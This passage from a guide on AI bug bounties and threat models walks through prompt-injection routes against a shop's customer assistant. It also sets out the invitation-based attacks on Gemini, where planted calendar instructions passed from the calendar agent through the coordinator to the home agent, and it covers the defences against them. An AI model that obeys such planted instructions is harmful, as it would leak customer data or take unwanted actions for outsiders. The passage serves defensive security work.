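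The narrower lookup doesn't stop the courier attack either, because the verified sender is the victim and the tool correctly opens their order. The shop can address this by passing the assistant only a date and a status from a fixed list, such as "out for delivery". An attacker could then still give a false date but couldn't insert an instruction.

A filter is still worth adding as a second layer and an alarm, since blocked emails show the shop that somebody is trying. But the shop should fix the tools first. The review changes its threat model as follows:

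| Part | Before the finding | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Customers' records and the shop's money | Also the money customers could lose by trusting a false reply |
| Attackers | Customers who ask for other people's orders or false refunds | Also anyone who plants instructions, including people with access to the courier's system |
| Untrusted text | None listed | Emails, attachments, delivery notes and courier messages |
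| Tools | The lookup opens any order | The lookup opens only the verified sender's orders, and the courier tool returns only a status and a date |
| Trust boundaries | The login to the order database | Also every point where outside text enters the model's input or the model calls a tool |

The shop should then add tests that plant instructions in delivery notes and courier messages. For the next bounty, it should add a dummy courier system that testers can write to in the test copy, and offer a reward for making the assistant give a customer false contact details. The shop no longer needs to pay for reports of emails that only make the model attempt a forbidden lookup, because the tool blocks the lookup and nobody is harmed, but it should still record them.

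### The invitation attacks on Gemini

On 22 February 2025, Nassi and colleagues reported through Google's bounty that calendar invitations, emails and shared documents could carry instructions to Gemini. EchoLeak, the emailed attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, exploited the same weakness. To trigger the attack on Gemini, the victim only had to ask it an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that week. In tests on the researchers' own accounts, Gemini deleted an appointment, opened windows, switched on a boiler, started a Zoom call that showed the user on video, and sent email subjects to an outside server.

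The paper counts 14 attack scenarios, but its evidence is stronger for some than for others. The claims that phishing and a self-spreading email attack would work are inferences from its other demonstrations, and the disinformation claim relies on someone else's earlier work.

Google had tried to contain such attacks by giving Gemini separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services. According to Nassi and colleagues, each agent's working text stayed private, and only a coordinating model could start another agent. But the coordinator read whatever each agent returned. An instruction in an invitation could therefore pass from the calendar agent to the coordinator, which then started the home agent. The design relied on an agent's output being safe to act on, even when an outsider had written part of it.

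Nassi and colleagues rated the risks with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored likelihood from 0 to 3 on six factors and took the average. Most of the attacks needed only a laptop (3), a computer science graduate's skills (2), no particular moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine request from the victim (2):

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

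A likelihood score of 2.4 or higher counted as "very likely". The impact rating was the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Opening the windows was rated critical because someone could photograph the resident at home.

The paper lists 14 risks, of which four were critical, two very high and four high. Those ten are 71% of the list, but the paper's headline figure is 73%. The difference may be because the researchers started the video call by two routes and counted it twice, which would give 11 out of 15.

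Other companies could use this method to rank the routes in their own threat models, but the average score can be misleading. An attack that required secret details of the assistant's design would score 0 for knowledge. If it scored 3 on every other factor, it would still average 2.5 and count as very likely, even if no outsider could get those details. A company should set a separate limit for any factor that can make an attack impossible.

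Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk after a combination of defences:

- isolating the agents from one another
- limiting how many tools one request can set off
- checking inputs and outputs against fixed rules
- asking the user to confirm actions after Gemini has read outside data
- comparing what Gemini would do with and without the outside text.

The researchers judged that an attacker would then need expert skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The likelihood score fell to 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any factor would have raised it to 1.33, and attacks with a critical impact would have rated high instead of medium. The lower rating is a forecast, because they had not attacked a version of Gemini with all these defences.

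Google asked for 90 days to fix the problems. In a statement included in the paper, it said it had extended user confirmations to risky actions involving Workspace data, other applications and connected devices. It had also improved its handling of suspicious links and deployed classifiers to detect injections. Its staff reran the original attacks with many variations. The confirmations address more than the reported invitations because they apply to an action wherever the instruction came from. Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working. It gave no success rates from before or after the changes.

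The weakness did not disappear. In January 2026, *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) described another malicious invitation that could influence Gemini's answers, though Google had quickly fixed the problem. Nassi and colleagues had already warned that a false restaurant listing on Google Maps could carry instructions to anyone who asked Gemini where to eat. They also warned about assistants that summarise incoming messages automatically, since these would read an attacker's text before the user asked for anything.

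### From the threat model to the bounty's rules

A company can also use what it already knows about attacks to design its bounty. Before Google published its 2023 reward criteria, its AI red team had listed the methods it considered most relevant and realistic for real attackers. Google used lessons from the team's exercises to define five categories for outside researchers: prompt attacks, training data extraction, model manipulation, inputs altered to fool a model, and model theft.

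Google paid for only some uses of these methods. Extracting training data qualified only if it exposed sensitive, non-public information, and an altered input qualified if it could reliably fool a security control. The red team's catalogue described how an attack might work, and the bounty criteria added what Google would lose.

Google also accepted flaws outside the five categories if they met the bounty's general conditions. A company needs an open category like this, because a bounty based only on its red team's catalogue would mostly bring in attacks the company had already thought of. Staff who work on both the bounty and red teaming can also help. Ryan Rinaldi, who co-wrote *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* (Crisp and Keller, 2023), managed Google's abuse bounty and also worked in red teaming. According to his biography in the paper, the two programmes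 must work together closely.

Microsoft designed its 2023 flaw categories as a common framework for outside researchers and its own engineers. It expected people to discover new types of flaw and promised to update the categories when needed. The categories have changed since then, but it isn't clear whether bounty reports contributed to the changes.

### Shared vocabularies

MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base that sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (the attacker's goal at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving that goal). In September 2025 it contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A collaboration with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase has contributed over 45 techniques and sub-techniques (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).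 ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a threat model that cites it should record the version.

A company can check its threat model against the techniques in ATLAS to find any it has missed. ATLAS also rates how much evidence there is for each technique. A "feasible" technique, for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. Users can filter by this rating to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

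ATLAS can also help a company find controls that stop several attacks. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques and looked for "chokepoints", techniques that the attackers relied on. The furniture shop can do the same on a small scale. One attack arrives in an email and the other in a delivery note, but both work only if the lookup tool opens another customer's order.

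OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* is much shorter. The first three risks in its August 2026 edition are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. An appendix maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP has a separate list for agents. The shop needs both lists because its assistant issues refunds.

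A vote by practitioners makes up three-quarters of the ranking, and incident records make up the other quarter. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote and the incident records sometimes differed sharply. Misinformation, for example, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records.

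Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Using a shared list such as OWASP's can also become a checkbox exercise. The shop's leaked order involves prompt injection, excessive agency and information disclosure, so a count of findings by category depends on which label the triager picks. None of those labels records that the shop numbers its orders in sequence. The double refund from the shop's bounty was an ordinary timing bug that doesn't fit neatly into any category on OWASP's list.

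The standard vocabularies don't match each other well. Microsoft warned that its categories don't always correspond one-to-one with those of ATLAS, OWASP or NIST. Among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, some classified reports by type of flaw and others by harm, impact or the attacker's tactic. A company should therefore first describe each finding in its own words, including the route, the failed assumption and the loss, then add the standard labels for searching and sharing reports.

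### When nobody reports anything

A threat model that relies only on bounty reports will gradually reflect what the bounty pays for. Google's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, so it can't show how common they are. Few outsiders can poison a vendor's training data or act as a dishonest employee at the courier. Researchers also favour flaws that their tools find quickly.

How much a lack of reports should reassure a company depends on how likely the testers were to find a flaw if it existed. Suppose the shop believes there is a 30% chance of a serious flaw in the way its assistant handles attachments, and a bounty round produces no reports of one. If the testers had an 80% chance of finding such a flaw, the probability that it exists falls to:

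0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If hardly anyone tried attachments and the chance of finding the flaw was only 20%, the probability falls much less:

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

Public incident records have the same weakness. Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injections hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but Invicti goes too far in concluding from low counts that the defences are working. Counts would also be low if companies fixed injections in their own assistants without telling anyone, or never noticed them.

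The shop should therefore record, next to each route in its threat model, how many hours testers spent on it, whether the rewards covered it and whether the test copy allowed them to try it. A route that testers spent forty hours on without finding anything calls for a different decision from one that nobody tried. The shop can offer a bonus for neglected routes in the next round, and pay a specialist to test the ones that bounty participants can't reach.
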